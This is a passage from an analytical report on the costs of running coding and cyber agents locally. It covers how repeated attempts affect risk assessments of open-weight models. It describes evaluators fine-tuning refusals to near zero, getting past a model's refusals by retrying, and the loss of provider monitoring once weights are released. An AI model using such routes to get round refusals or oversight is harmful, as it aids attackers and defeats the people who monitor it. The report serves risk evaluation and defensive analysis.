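Satori-SWE matched the larger model with a tenth as many patches, but much of its advantage was already present in its first patch. Going from one patch to 50 raised its score by 5.8 points to 41.6%, and that gain includes the effect of using a reward model and tests to select the final patch. The model can revise its patches without a verifier, but the 41.6% score still depends on one.

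A better test of revision uses the same model for both strategies. Zeng and colleagues gave Satori-SWE the correct files and let it write 20 patches over four rounds. They report that this used patches more efficiently than choosing among up to 50 independent ones. Reinforcement learning without revision still improved the model's first patches, but later rounds brought no steady improvement. Producing ten patches through revision took 16.6 seconds per issue, compared with 92.8 seconds for generating ten and selecting among them with tests.

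Zeng and colleagues leave using EvoScale with full agents to future work. An agent's record is much longer than a patch, so several records would be hard to fit into one prompt. The prompt refinement used in the capture-the-flag experiments avoids this problem by passing on only a short note.

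## What an attempt costs on the user's own hardware

Local attempts have no per-call fee, and no provider monitors them, but each one uses electricity and time on a machine that somebody had to buy or rent. The agent also needs a computer on which to run commands and tests.

The electricity is easy to estimate:

electricity cost per attempt = (tokens / throughput) × power × price.

Throughput is the total number of tokens the machine generates per second across all concurrent attempts. Suppose an attempt produces 20,000 output tokens on a machine that has a throughput of 500 tokens per second and draws 0.6 kW, with electricity at $0.20 per kWh. The attempt uses 40 seconds of machine time and costs about $0.0013 in electricity, so 250 attempts take 2.8 hours and cost $0.33.

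The 500 tokens per second is an assumed rate for a machine running many attempts at once. A single attempt runs much more slowly. García-Carrasco and colleagues measured 41.5 tokens per second for the 8-bit version of Qwen3.8-27B on one 96 GB graphics card (an Nvidia RTX PRO 6000), and 23.3 for the full-precision version. Their agents also wrote far more than 20,000 tokens. On the four hardest vulnerability tasks, the median run of the 8-bit model produced about 150,000 tokens and lasted 73 minutes.

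| Case | Machine time per attempt | Electricity per attempt | 250 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 tokens at an assumed 500 per second | 40 seconds | $0.0013 | 2.8 hours, $0.33 |
| 20,000 tokens at the measured 41.5 per second | 8 minutes | $0.016 | 33 hours, $4 |
| Median run on the hard vulnerability tasks | 73 minutes | $0.15 | 12.7 days, $37 |

All three rows assume 0.6 kW and $0.20 per kWh. The third uses the measured duration of the whole run, including prompt processing and tool calls. Even in that row, the electricity for 250 attempts costs only roughly $40, but the user waits almost two weeks.

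The 0.6 kW is roughly what one large graphics card draws, and the rest of the computer needs power too. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) measured a SWE-bench agent on Nvidia's Blackwell cards and found that readings from the graphics hardware alone miss about 44% of the system's energy. If the same share holds here, the whole computer draws about 1.1 kW and every cost in the table nearly doubles.

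*TokWatt* (2026), a database of energy estimates, gives 321 Wh for one coding-agent session, with a range of 41 to 1,200 Wh. At $0.20 per kWh, a session costs 6 cents, with a range of 1 to 24 cents. The 73-minute run uses about 730 Wh, which is within the energy range, while the 40-second attempt uses under 7 Wh, which is far below it. The *TokWatt* figures are only a rough check because they are based on three estimates and a session may include several tasks, but they suggest that a fraction of a cent is too low for a typical agent run.

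### The machine and the tests

Adding the price of the hardware gives

cost per attempt = (tokens / throughput) × (power × price + H / L),

where H is what the machine cost and L is the number of hours it will run before the owner replaces it. A $2,500 graphics card that runs continuously for three years costs about $0.10 per hour, slightly less than its electricity. If the owner uses it for one hour a day over the same period, it costs $2.28 per hour. The 250 short attempts in the first row then cost $6.70 instead of $0.33, and nearly all of that is the card.

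A user with occasional work can rent a GPU instead. The 8 GPU-hours in the capture-the-flag study cost just under $36, or just under $4.50 per hour. At that rate, 2.8 hours would cost about $12.50.

Commands and tests run mostly on the CPU. In *Where Does the Energy Go?*, the graphics hardware drew about 800 W while the model generated text and about 150 W while a tool ran. With only one agent, an expensive graphics card therefore sits nearly idle during every test. Running several agents at once avoids this, because some can generate text while others run tests.

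With many attempts, testing the patches can take longer than generating them. Selecting among 500 patches with 30 reproduction tests, as Wei and colleagues did, takes up to 15,000 test runs per issue. If each run takes 30 seconds on one processor core, the total is 125 core-hours, or about eight hours on a 16-core machine. A fast model may take minutes to make a single attempt.

Agents can also tie up the machine without producing anything. In a preliminary run, the smallest model García-Carrasco and colleagues tested got into a loop that filled the disk, so they limited how much each run could write. In the main experiment, 17 of the 360 runs ended because a shell command had not returned after ten minutes.

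On the four hard tasks, the 117 failed runs used 94% of all tokens. The median failed run used 7.7 million tokens and the median successful run used 1.0 million, counting the prompt again at every step. Users therefore have good reason to stop a run that is making no progress. *AgentStop* (2026) describes a method for ending local agents' runs early to save energy.

### Why repeated sampling suits a local machine

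To generate one token, a graphics card has to read the model's parameters from its memory. Qwen3.8-27B's parameters take up 54 GB at full precision and 27 GB at 8 bits. Multiplying these sizes by the measured generation speeds gives about 1.3 and 1.1 terabytes read per second. These rates are close, which suggests that reading memory, rather than arithmetic, limited the speed in both cases.

A card running several attempts can batch them, reading the parameters once to produce the next token of every attempt. Up to a point, each attempt keeps almost its full speed, and total throughput grows with the size of the batch. Twelve attempts at 41.5 tokens per second would give about the 500 tokens per second assumed in the first example. Each would still take eight minutes, but one would finish every 40 seconds on average. The figure of 500 is plausible for this card, but García-Carrasco and colleagues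 did not measure batches.

Memory limits the batch. For each attempt, the card stores intermediate results for every token so far, known as the key-value cache. The dimensions that Qwen, Alibaba's model team, publishes for Qwen3.8-27B give its size. The model has 64 layers, but only 16 of them store results for every token. Each of the 16 keeps two vectors of 256 numbers for each of four attention heads, so a token needs

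16 × 2 × 4 × 256 = 32,768 numbers,

or about 66 kilobytes at two bytes per number. An attempt with a record of 100,000 tokens needs 6.6 GB.

| Card and version of the model | Memory left for attempts | Attempts with 20,000 tokens each | Attempts with 100,000 tokens each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 GB card, 4-bit (14 GB) | 18 GB | 13 | 2 |
| 32 GB card, 8-bit (27 GB) | 5 GB | 3 | 0 |
| 96 GB card, 8-bit (27 GB) | 69 GB | 52 | 10 |

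These are upper limits, because the serving software also needs some memory. Long attempts and large batches compete for the same memory, so a user with a 32 GB card can run a dozen short attempts together or two long ones. Long attempts therefore use more of the card's capacity than a user would expect from their token counts.

Sharing the prompt saves some of this memory. Every attempt at a task begins with the same instructions, tool descriptions and bug report, so the server can process that text once and keep one copy of the results. With a 10,000-token prompt and 12 attempts, this reduces the memory the prompt takes up from 7.9 GB to 0.7 GB. Brown and colleagues count the prompt only once when they estimate the computation needed for repeated sampling.

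Agents save more computation by reusing results within an attempt than across attempts. Two attempts share only the text before their first action, but each attempt sends its own growing record back to the model at every step. The median hard run of Qwen3.8-27B at 8 bits made 179 tool calls and processed 11.2 million tokens, about 75 for each token it wrote. A server that keeps earlier results in memory has to process only the new text at each step. Scaffolds that delete or rewrite earlier parts of the record lose this benefit, and Qwen says leaving the model's earlier reasoning in place improves the reuse of stored results.

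The user also doesn't need quick replies. Brown and colleagues point out that chat services often keep batches small to answer quickly, which leaves some of the hardware's capacity unused. Someone who starts 250 attempts in the evening cares only about when the first one succeeds or the last one finishes.

Data centres can use large batches too, and they have more customers to fill them. *AgentStop* reports that a large efficiency gap remains between local and cloud hardware, even though local models have been improving two- to threefold per year on non-agent tasks. Repeated sampling makes a local machine more efficient than a single chat does, but probably not more efficient than a busy server.

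### Quantisation

Quantisation stores each parameter with fewer bits. Open models usually come with 16 bits per parameter, or two bytes, so 27 billion parameters take up 54 GB. Rounding them to 8 or 4 bits cuts this to about 27 or 14 GB. The model then fits on a card with less memory, and the card reads less data for each token.

García-Carrasco and colleagues ran the same models at different precisions, with 30 runs for each version:

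| Model | Bits per parameter | Size | Runs solved, of 30 | Median duration on the hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 16 | 54 GB | 18 | 46 minutes |
| | 8 | 27 GB | 17 | 25 minutes |
| | 4 | 14 GB | 19 | 26 minutes |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 16 | 70 GB | 14 | 9 minutes |
| | 8 | 35 GB | 18 | 6 minutes |
| | 4 | 18 GB | 15 | 14 minutes |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 16 | 54 GB | 21 | 120 minutes (the limit) |
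| | 8 | 27 GB | 21 | 73 minutes |

The quantised versions solved 90 of 150 runs, compared with 85 for the originals, so there is no sign that quantisation made the models worse at solving tasks overall. Using fewer bits did not always make a model faster. The 4-bit version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B was slower than the original on all ten tasks, probably because the software has to convert the parameters back to a higher precision before each multiplication.

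That model is a mixture of experts that uses only 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token. It ran several times faster than the 27-billion-parameter model of the same generation and solved the same number of hard runs at full precision. However, it needs more memory. Its speed advantage also probably shrinks in large batches, because different attempts use different experts and the card has to read more of the model.

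Qwen3.8-27B solved the same number of runs at 8 bits as at 16 bits, but the 8-bit version solved four more of the hard runs and four fewer of the easy ones. Two of the gains came from its greater speed. Some of the losses came from running test commands without a time limit. On one task, the 16-bit version set a limit on 20 of its test commands, while the 8-bit version set none on its 12. Two of the 8-bit version's three runs on that task ended when a command hung. With only three runs per task, these differences could be chance.

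*Beyond Accuracy* (Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result in competitive programming. It compared four models at 16 bits with two kinds of 4-bit version on 115 OJBench problems, with three runs per problem. The agents could test their code up to about five times before answering. No difference in accuracy was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

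This result is weaker than it sounds because the scores were low and the uncertainty was large. All six quantised Qwen versions scored below their originals. The largest drop was in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, from 13.9% to 10.7%, with a 95% interval for the loss of 0.6 to 6.1 percentage points. Quantisation had a clearer effect on behaviour. At full precision, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 17 problems without testing its code and 10 after testing it. One of its 4-bit versions solved none without testing and 25 after testing.

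García-Carrasco and colleagues cite older, less favourable results from Dong and colleagues, who found that 4-bit models lost 1% to 3% on planning and tool use but 10% to 15% on realistic applications.

Quantisation may be worthwhile for a user who makes many attempts, even if it slightly lowers the chance that each one succeeds. For example, if it lowers that chance from 13.9% to 10.7% but lets the user make two attempts in the time of one, the chance that at least one succeeds rises to 20.3%. The user needs a reliable verifier to benefit.

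### Local attempts compared with hosted ones

In 2024, an open model on a hosted service was already much cheaper per attempt than a closed one. These are the prices behind Brown and colleagues' comparison on SWE-bench Lite:

| Model | Attempts per issue | Price per attempt | Issues solved | Total | Price per solved issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 5 | $0.0072 | 29.62% | $10.80 | $0.12 |
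| GPT-4o | 1 | $0.13 | 24.00% | $39 | $0.54 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | $0.17 | 26.70% | $51 | $0.64 |

The DeepSeek figure is coverage, so its lead over the closed models may disappear once a verifier has to choose the patch. Pan and colleagues' verifier picked a correct patch for 79% of covered issues when choosing among eight attempts. At that rate, five DeepSeek attempts would solve about 23% of the issues, slightly fewer than either closed model, for about a quarter of the price.

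Prices have changed a great deal since then. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token for a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. But newer agents use many more tokens, and open models may use the most. In the July 2026 Cybench experiment by Kassianik and colleagues, the total spending works out to these amounts per successful attempt:

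- DeepSeek V4 Flash, with a limit of $0.80 per attempt: $0.34
- GPT-5.5: $0.39
- DeepSeek V4 Flash, with a limit of $2.10: $0.48
- Claude Opus 4.8: $1.06

The open model lost almost all of its advantage over the best closed one because it made about seven times as many tool calls. Kassianik and colleagues included only the models in these amounts and counted shell commands and Python runs as free, which favours an agent that uses many of them.

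When a model fits on one card, a local user saves the hosted price of each attempt. *Qwen 3.6 27B* (2026), a page from Morph, which hosts the model, lists $0.289 per million input tokens and $2.40 per million output tokens. An attempt with 20,000 output tokens and ten times as many input tokens would cost about 11 cents. A $2,500 card pays for itself after roughly 24,000 such attempts, which take 11 days of continuous work at 500 tokens per second, or about five months at the measured single-attempt speed. Both estimates leave out the cost of the rest of the computer and the time for processing prompts.

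Running the model locally can save more on long attempts. The median hard run of Qwen3.6-27B processed 9 million tokens, which would cost $2.81 at Morph's prices or about $0.15 in electricity on the user's own hardware. The $2.81 is an upper limit, since many services charge less for input they have already processed.

### Which models fit on one card

The strongest open coding models that fit on a consumer graphics card in 2026 have around 30 billion parameters. The sizes below follow from the parameter counts, and the scores come from the Qwen team.

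| Model | Size at 16, 8 and 4 bits | Hardware | SWE-bench Pro | Terminal Bench 2.1 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 54, 27 and 14 GB | One card | 61.7% | 73.0% | – |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 54, 27 and 14 GB | One card | 53.5% | 63.4% | 77.2% |
| Muse Glimmer-30B (Meta) | 60, 30 and 15 GB | One card | 51.2% | 51.7% | – |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 794, 397 and 199 GB | Server | – | – | 76.2% |
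| Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | 4,800, 2,400 and 1,200 GB | Server | – | – | – |

"One card" means a 24 GB card at 4 bits or, for the two 27-billion-parameter models, a 32 GB card at 8 bits with little room for context. García-Carrasco and colleagues note that some quantised versions of the newer models have not been officially released, so a user may have to make one or rely on someone else's. The largest model, from Qwen, would need at least thirteen 96 GB cards even at 4 bits. A mixture of experts saves time but not memory, since any expert may be needed for the next token.

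According to Alibaba Cloud, Qwen3.6-27B slightly outperforms the previous generation's 397-billion-parameter model on SWE-bench Verified. Such comparisons need care because the developer chose the scaffold and ran the tests. In Qwen's table, Qwen3.8-27B scores 61.7% on SWE-bench Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scores 53.4%, but these numbers are not comparable because Qwen corrected faulty tasks before testing its own models and used Anthropic's published score for Opus. On Terminal Bench, Opus leads in the same table, 78.2% to 73.0%.

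An independent researcher, posting on Qwen's page for Qwen3.6-27B, reports a much higher score of 90.0% on SWE-bench Verified with the 8-bit version, compared with 67.8% in a simple scaffold. If true, this shows how much can depend on the scaffold. The researcher used 12 gaming cards modified to hold 48 GB each, and the smallest setup that works needs four. Nobody appears to have confirmed the result independently, and part of the software is secret. A score of 90.0% would also require solving at least 17 of the 67 issues that fewer than 5% of published systems have solved, so the model may be reproducing some fixes from its training data.

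Using an even smaller model to get more attempts helps only on tasks that model can solve. With the same amount of computation, Brown and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct covered more problems than the 70-billion-parameter version on three sets of mathematics problems, but the larger model was almost always better on competitive programming. In García-Carrasco and colleagues' experiment, the 4- and 9-billion-parameter models failed all of their 24 runs on the hard tasks. Shortening a model's reasoning can also be counterproductive. Qwen warns that a lower reasoning setting may lead to more failures and retries, and so use more tokens in total.

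### How far local models trail the frontier

In 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the best models that run on a single gaming card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090 at under $2,500, matched the best models of any kind from 6 to 12 months earlier. The comparison used four general measures, including science questions and users' preferences between chatbots, but no agent tasks. Epoch AI cautions that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the real lag may be somewhat longer. Its data end in August 2025 and predate all the models in the table above.

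Newer estimates cover open models of any size, most of which need a server. On Epoch AI's general capability index, the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. For cyber capabilities, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the leading open model in October 2026. A model small enough for one graphics card presumably trails by more.

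Public benchmarks may make these gaps look too small. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones, which developers can't train on, and found that the public ones understated the lag by almost a factor of two. Some of the difference may come from the hosting services testers used, since these can run open models in degraded form. Local users can avoid that problem because they control the precision and settings, but only if the full model fits in memory.

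## Judging an open model's risk when attempts are unlimited

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer has to judge what people could do with it. A test with one attempt per task understates what a user who keeps retrying can achieve. If the agent completes an exploit in only 1% of attempts, the test will usually miss it, but hundreds of attempts would probably produce it.

The developer of a hosted model can respond to such a mistake by adding safeguards or closing accounts. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that a developer can do neither after releasing the weights. The same weights also become more useful as other tools improve and hardware gets cheaper. Shum and colleagues' verifier, choosing among the same attempts as an older one, raised the share of issues solved by over ten percentage points. If the cost of an attempt falls to a tenth, a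 budget for 12 attempts pays for 120, and the chance of succeeding at least once at that exploit rises from 11% to 70%.

### How many attempts evaluators make

The number of attempts varies widely between evaluations. Most of the counts below come from a comparison in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, and the last row comes from a 2026 comparison by AISI. The last two columns give the chance that every attempt fails.

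| Evaluation | Attempts per task | Agent succeeds in 1% of attempts | Agent succeeds in 10% of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 3 | 97% | 73% |
| NYU CTF | 5 | 95% | 59% |
| UK and US institutes' test of OpenAI's o1 | 10 | 90% | 35% |
| OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini system card | 12 | 89% | 28% |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet system card | 30 | 74% | 4% |
| AISI's comparison of open and closed models | 5 | 95% | 59% |

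Thirty attempts at each task will reveal nearly all the tasks an agent solves one time in ten, but will miss about three quarters of those it solves one time in a hundred.

For the o3 card, OpenAI ran each capture-the-flag challenge 16 times and reported pass@12. On professional-level challenges, o3 reached 59% and o4-mini 41%. The card describes these scores as likely lower bounds because better scaffolding could raise them.

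OpenAI uses pass@12 for some evaluations, but the gpt-oss model card uses pass@1 for software repair on SWE-bench Verified, because a real engineer would not have the hidden tests to check a change against. This matches the metric to the verifier a user would have. But pass@1 underestimates what someone could achieve with many attempts and a trained verifier to choose among them, and best@k would be a better measure for that case.

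Some evaluators repeat attempts only to get a steadier average. AISI's comparison gives the average success rate, which, unlike coverage, does not rise with the number of attempts. McFadyen and colleagues also made five attempts per task, and counted a task as within a model's reach only if at least two succeeded. This rule is sensible for comparing generations of models because it excludes lucky successes, but an attacker trying to capture a flag needs only one success, even a lucky one.

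Many developers have published less than this. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares how developers tried to bring out their models' full abilities. Two developers described repeated or parallel attempts, two mentioned none, and three had reported no tests.

### Raising the number until scores level off

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* asks evaluators to raise the number and length of attempts until the score stops rising, and to show that it has stopped. It recommends a separate assessment for targets that an attacker cannot reset.

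There is also a legal reason for the proposal. According to the paper, American courts may hold a developer responsible for foreseeable modifications to a model. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have covered modified versions of a model if the fine-tuning stayed within a set amount of compute. A fixed compute budget for the simulated attacker fits that kind of rule.

It is harder to show that a score has levelled off than it sounds. McFadyen and colleagues use this measure of growth at the largest budget they tested:

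growth = (score at the full budget − score at half the budget) / log₁₀ 2.

Under this standard, growth is weak if the score rises by less than 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, or less than 0.3 points when the budget doubles. On a benchmark of 70 tasks, one more solved task adds 1.4 points to coverage, so the evaluator would have to see no new solutions when the budget doubles. Even that would not rule out tasks that the agent solves once in a thousand attempts. The best-known coverage curve for a coding agent would not meet the same standard applied to attempts instead of tokens. It was still growing by about 16 points per tenfold increase when Brown and colleagues stopped at 250 attempts.

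A curve can also be flat because of the test rather than the model. McFadyen and colleagues warn that time limits, caps on the number of turns and poor handling of long records can stop a score from rising. They recommend publishing the whole curve, with the conditions that produced it, and comparing models at the same budgets. The curve shows what people with different budgets could do, from someone with little money at the low end to a well-funded group at the high end.

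Evaluators in 2026 still use fixed budgets, partly because comparisons over time require them. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates the longest tasks, measured by how long they take a human, that a model can complete with 80% reliability. It allows only 2.5 million tokens per task, which AISI says understates what the newest models can do. Without the limit, those models succeed too often on AISI's tasks to produce an estimate.

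AISI allows much longer attempts on simulated networks, known as cyber ranges, but runs only a few. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) describes tests on a company network with stronger security than AISI's earlier ranges and no deliberately planted route in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. The median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). At that price, 12 attempts would cost about $2,000 and 300 would cost about $50,000. Spending $50,000 on one task is a lot for an evaluation, but not for a criminal group with a valuable target.

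Evaluators of open models also have more versions to test. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes a continuously changing ecosystem of thousands of models and notes that it is expensive to fine-tune each one to see what an attacker could make of it. Running hundreds of attempts on each version would multiply that cost.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

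Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as it could. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They first used reinforcement learning to bring the model's refusals of unsafe prompts close to zero, then trained separate versions for biology and cybersecurity.

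Wallace and colleagues trained the cybersecurity version on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, giving it a terminal and a web browser. They blocked websites with published solutions and kept the professional-level challenges for the final test. They measured success as pass@12 from 16 attempts, as in the o3 evaluation. The trained version scored three percentage points below o3, and its gain over the original gpt-oss was within the margin of error.

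The model also attempted five simulated networks, 30 times each. Neither it nor o3 completed any of them unaided. After 30 failures on a network, the 95% confidence upper bound on the success rate is still about 10% per attempt, so this result doesn't rule out that a user who keeps trying could succeed.

Most failures came from the model's general weaknesses as an agent, such as giving up on promising approaches, wasting time on slow commands and making errors with tools. The model did not try to use the browser in 74% of attempts, and it found useful information with it in only 4%. Some of these weaknesses depend on the scaffold, so someone could reduce them after release without retraining the model. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their scaffolds were simple and that more elaborate ones have improved results elsewhere.

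They also tried other ways to use more computing. In one, the model proposed several possible commands at each step and chose one itself, which added no more than four points. In biology, taking the most common of many answers to a question brought no improvement. Both methods lack a reliable verifier. For capture-the-flag challenges, where the flag confirms success, Wallace and colleagues extrapolated the coverage curve with the formula

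pass@k = 100 · (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)),

where p is the success rate of one attempt and α reduces the value of repeated attempts. With α at 0.5, for example, 100 attempts would count as only ten independent ones. The fitted curve reached 75% on professional challenges at 367 attempts.

That number is a rough guide at best. It is more than 20 times the 16 attempts in the data, and the formula assumes that coverage eventually reaches 100%. Wallace and colleagues interpret α as correlation between attempts, but differences in task difficulty flatten a curve in the same way. The paper also gives the target as 75% in the text but 50% in a figure caption.

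Wallace and colleagues consider hundreds of attempts feasible for well-resourced attackers working offline, for instance on open-source code, but think that needing so many would likely deter attacks on live systems. Offline attackers may need fewer resources than this suggests. According to OpenAI's model card, gpt-oss-120b fits on a single 80 GB graphics card. If each attempt used $0.15 of electricity, as estimated earlier for a long local run of another model, 367 attempts would cost about $55 per challenge.

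OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach the company's "High" risk level in biology or cybersecurity. The researcher Daniel Kang and two organisations that evaluate models for dangerous capabilities, METR and SecureBio, reviewed the method. OpenAI adopted 11 of their 22 recommendations, including nine of the 12 they had marked most urgent.

The decision to release gpt-oss also relied on marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what people can already do with other models. In biology, existing open models came close to gpt-oss on most tests. In cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss only with o3, so the comparison does not show how much risk it added beyond the open models of the time. They caution against considering marginal risk alone, because successive releases could each add a little risk and together reach a dangerous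 level.

### AISI's comparison of open and closed models

In July 2026, AISI published its first analysis of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in cybersecurity. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The tasks cover skills such as reverse engineering and web exploitation. Eighteen of them suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, and eight require an expert with more than ten years of security experience.

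GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In AISI's unpublished tests from January to September 2025, open models had trailed by six to ten months. On cyber ranges, GLM-5.2 trailed by just under seven months.

AISI lists several limits on these findings:

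- It made no special effort to bring out the open models' full abilities, so it probably underestimates them slightly.
- It has fewer ranges than individual tasks, so it treats the seven-month figure as weaker evidence.
- The ranges have no active defenders, and the agent pays no penalty for setting off alerts.
- The results say nothing about capabilities outside cybersecurity.
- They do not predict whether open models will match the jump made by two closed models in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

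AISI's average also doesn't show how the models would compare over hundreds of attempts. Two models with the same average can have different coverage if one always solves the same half of the tasks and the other has a 50% chance of solving any task on each attempt. After ten attempts, the first would still have solved only half the tasks, while the second would have solved nearly all of them.

At the developers' own prices, one 100-million-token attempt at a range cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so one Claude attempt cost as much as about 71 with DeepSeek. But DeepSeek V4-Pro made less progress than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the main range, and AISI did not test whether dozens of attempts would make up for that.

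A model with a low average score can still succeed occasionally. Kimi K3 got only about halfway through The Last Ones on average, while the best US models averaged 28.5 of the 32 steps, but it succeeded in one of its ten attempts. From that one success, UK AISI / CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, if someone directs it and gives it initial access. If its true success rate is 10%, 22 attempts would give a 90% chance of at least one success.

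The agencies published their assessment four days before Moonshot AI's deadline for releasing Kimi K3's weights. Moonshot has since released them. According to TechInformed, the model has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at 4 bits each, these take up 1.4 terabytes, which requires at least fifteen 96 GB graphics cards to hold. Unlimited private attempts with this model are therefore realistic for an organisation or someone renting a server, but not for a person with a gaming computer.

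### Does local use add risk?

One argument that releasing a model's weights raises its risk is that the developer loses control over attempts. A hosted service can charge for every attempt, limit how many a customer makes, keep records and close accounts, but it can't do any of this to someone running a private copy. AISI adds that filters for harmful requests also depend on controlling access, and that people with the weights can often reverse a model's training to refuse.

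Open models lose these controls, but the controls vary in effectiveness. In Kassianik and colleagues' Cybench experiment, one closed model refused every attempt, while the highest-scoring one rarely refused. Refusals are also weak protection against repeated attempts. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's tasks, AISI got past the refusals by retrying a few times. A hosted provider could notice repeated retries and close the account, but nobody would see them on a private machine. None of these studies measured how many attempts a determined customer gets before a provider intervenes.

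Customers of closed services can also make repeated attempts, and with better models, as long as the provider allows them to continue. An evaluator therefore should not compare an open model's coverage after 100 attempts with a closed model's score after one. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that an open model adds little risk if it only replicates capabilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere. But the agencies that tested Kimi K3 switched off the closed models' safeguards, which members of the public can't do. An open model several months behind may be the best one available to someone whose requests a closed service would block.

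Stronger models may also gain more from extra compute. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer closed models solved harder capture-the-flag tasks, solved them more consistently and used fewer tokens per success. However, like AISI's results on token limits, this evidence is about longer attempts rather than more attempts.

Few studies compare open and closed models directly, and their results are mixed. When AISI raised the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million and used its full set of 96 tasks, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro still matched the same closed models. On The Last Ones, however, GLM-5.2 eventually fell behind Opus 4.6. Closed models may therefore have a larger advantage on longer tasks.

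More attempts help only if the model has some chance of success. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 failed to gain full control through any of 41 vulnerabilities in the software that runs web code in Chrome, while the best closed models gained it through 20 on average. If each task had one attempt, 41 failures would still be compatible with an average success rate of up to 7%. The result therefore shows a large difference in ability, but it doesn't rule out that Kimi K3 could succeed with more attempts.

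Live targets give an attacker less room to persist. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failed attempt has a probability d of alerting defenders who then shut the attacker out for good. With no other limit on attempts, the attacker's chance of eventual success is

p / (p + d(1 − p)).

This is the same formula as the ceiling for an imperfect verifier, with detection in place of false acceptance.

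| Success rate per attempt | No detection | 1% of failures detected | 10% detected | All detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 50% | 9% | 1% |
| 10% | 100% | 92% | 53% | 10% |
| 50% | 100% | 99% | 91% | 50% |

Even modest detection removes most of what a weak model gains from repeated attempts, while a strong model loses little. This calculation assumes a single target. An attacker who doesn't care which company they break into can make one attempt at each of 300 companies. At a 1% success rate per attempt, they have a 95% chance of breaking into at least one, provided the companies don't warn each other.

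None of the experiments described here measured d. AISI's earlier ranges had no defensive tools. Zero Energy has automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI system responds to alerts, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. According to Help Net Security, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result does not prove a model could evade a capable security team. AISI plans to add active defences to its ranges, which would provide the first direct evidence of d.

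Defenders can run the same open models without sending confidential code or logs to another company. They also have an advantage in finding flaws in their own software, since they can reset it as often as they like and no one penalises failed attempts. AISI says that defenders have reported significant advances in finding vulnerabilities with recent models. But finding a flaw protects users only after the developer fixes it and they install the fix, and an attacker needs only one working exploit against a system that hasn't been updated.

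AISI regards the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare with the best closed models before similar abilities become available without safeguards. In July, it estimated this lag at four to seven months.
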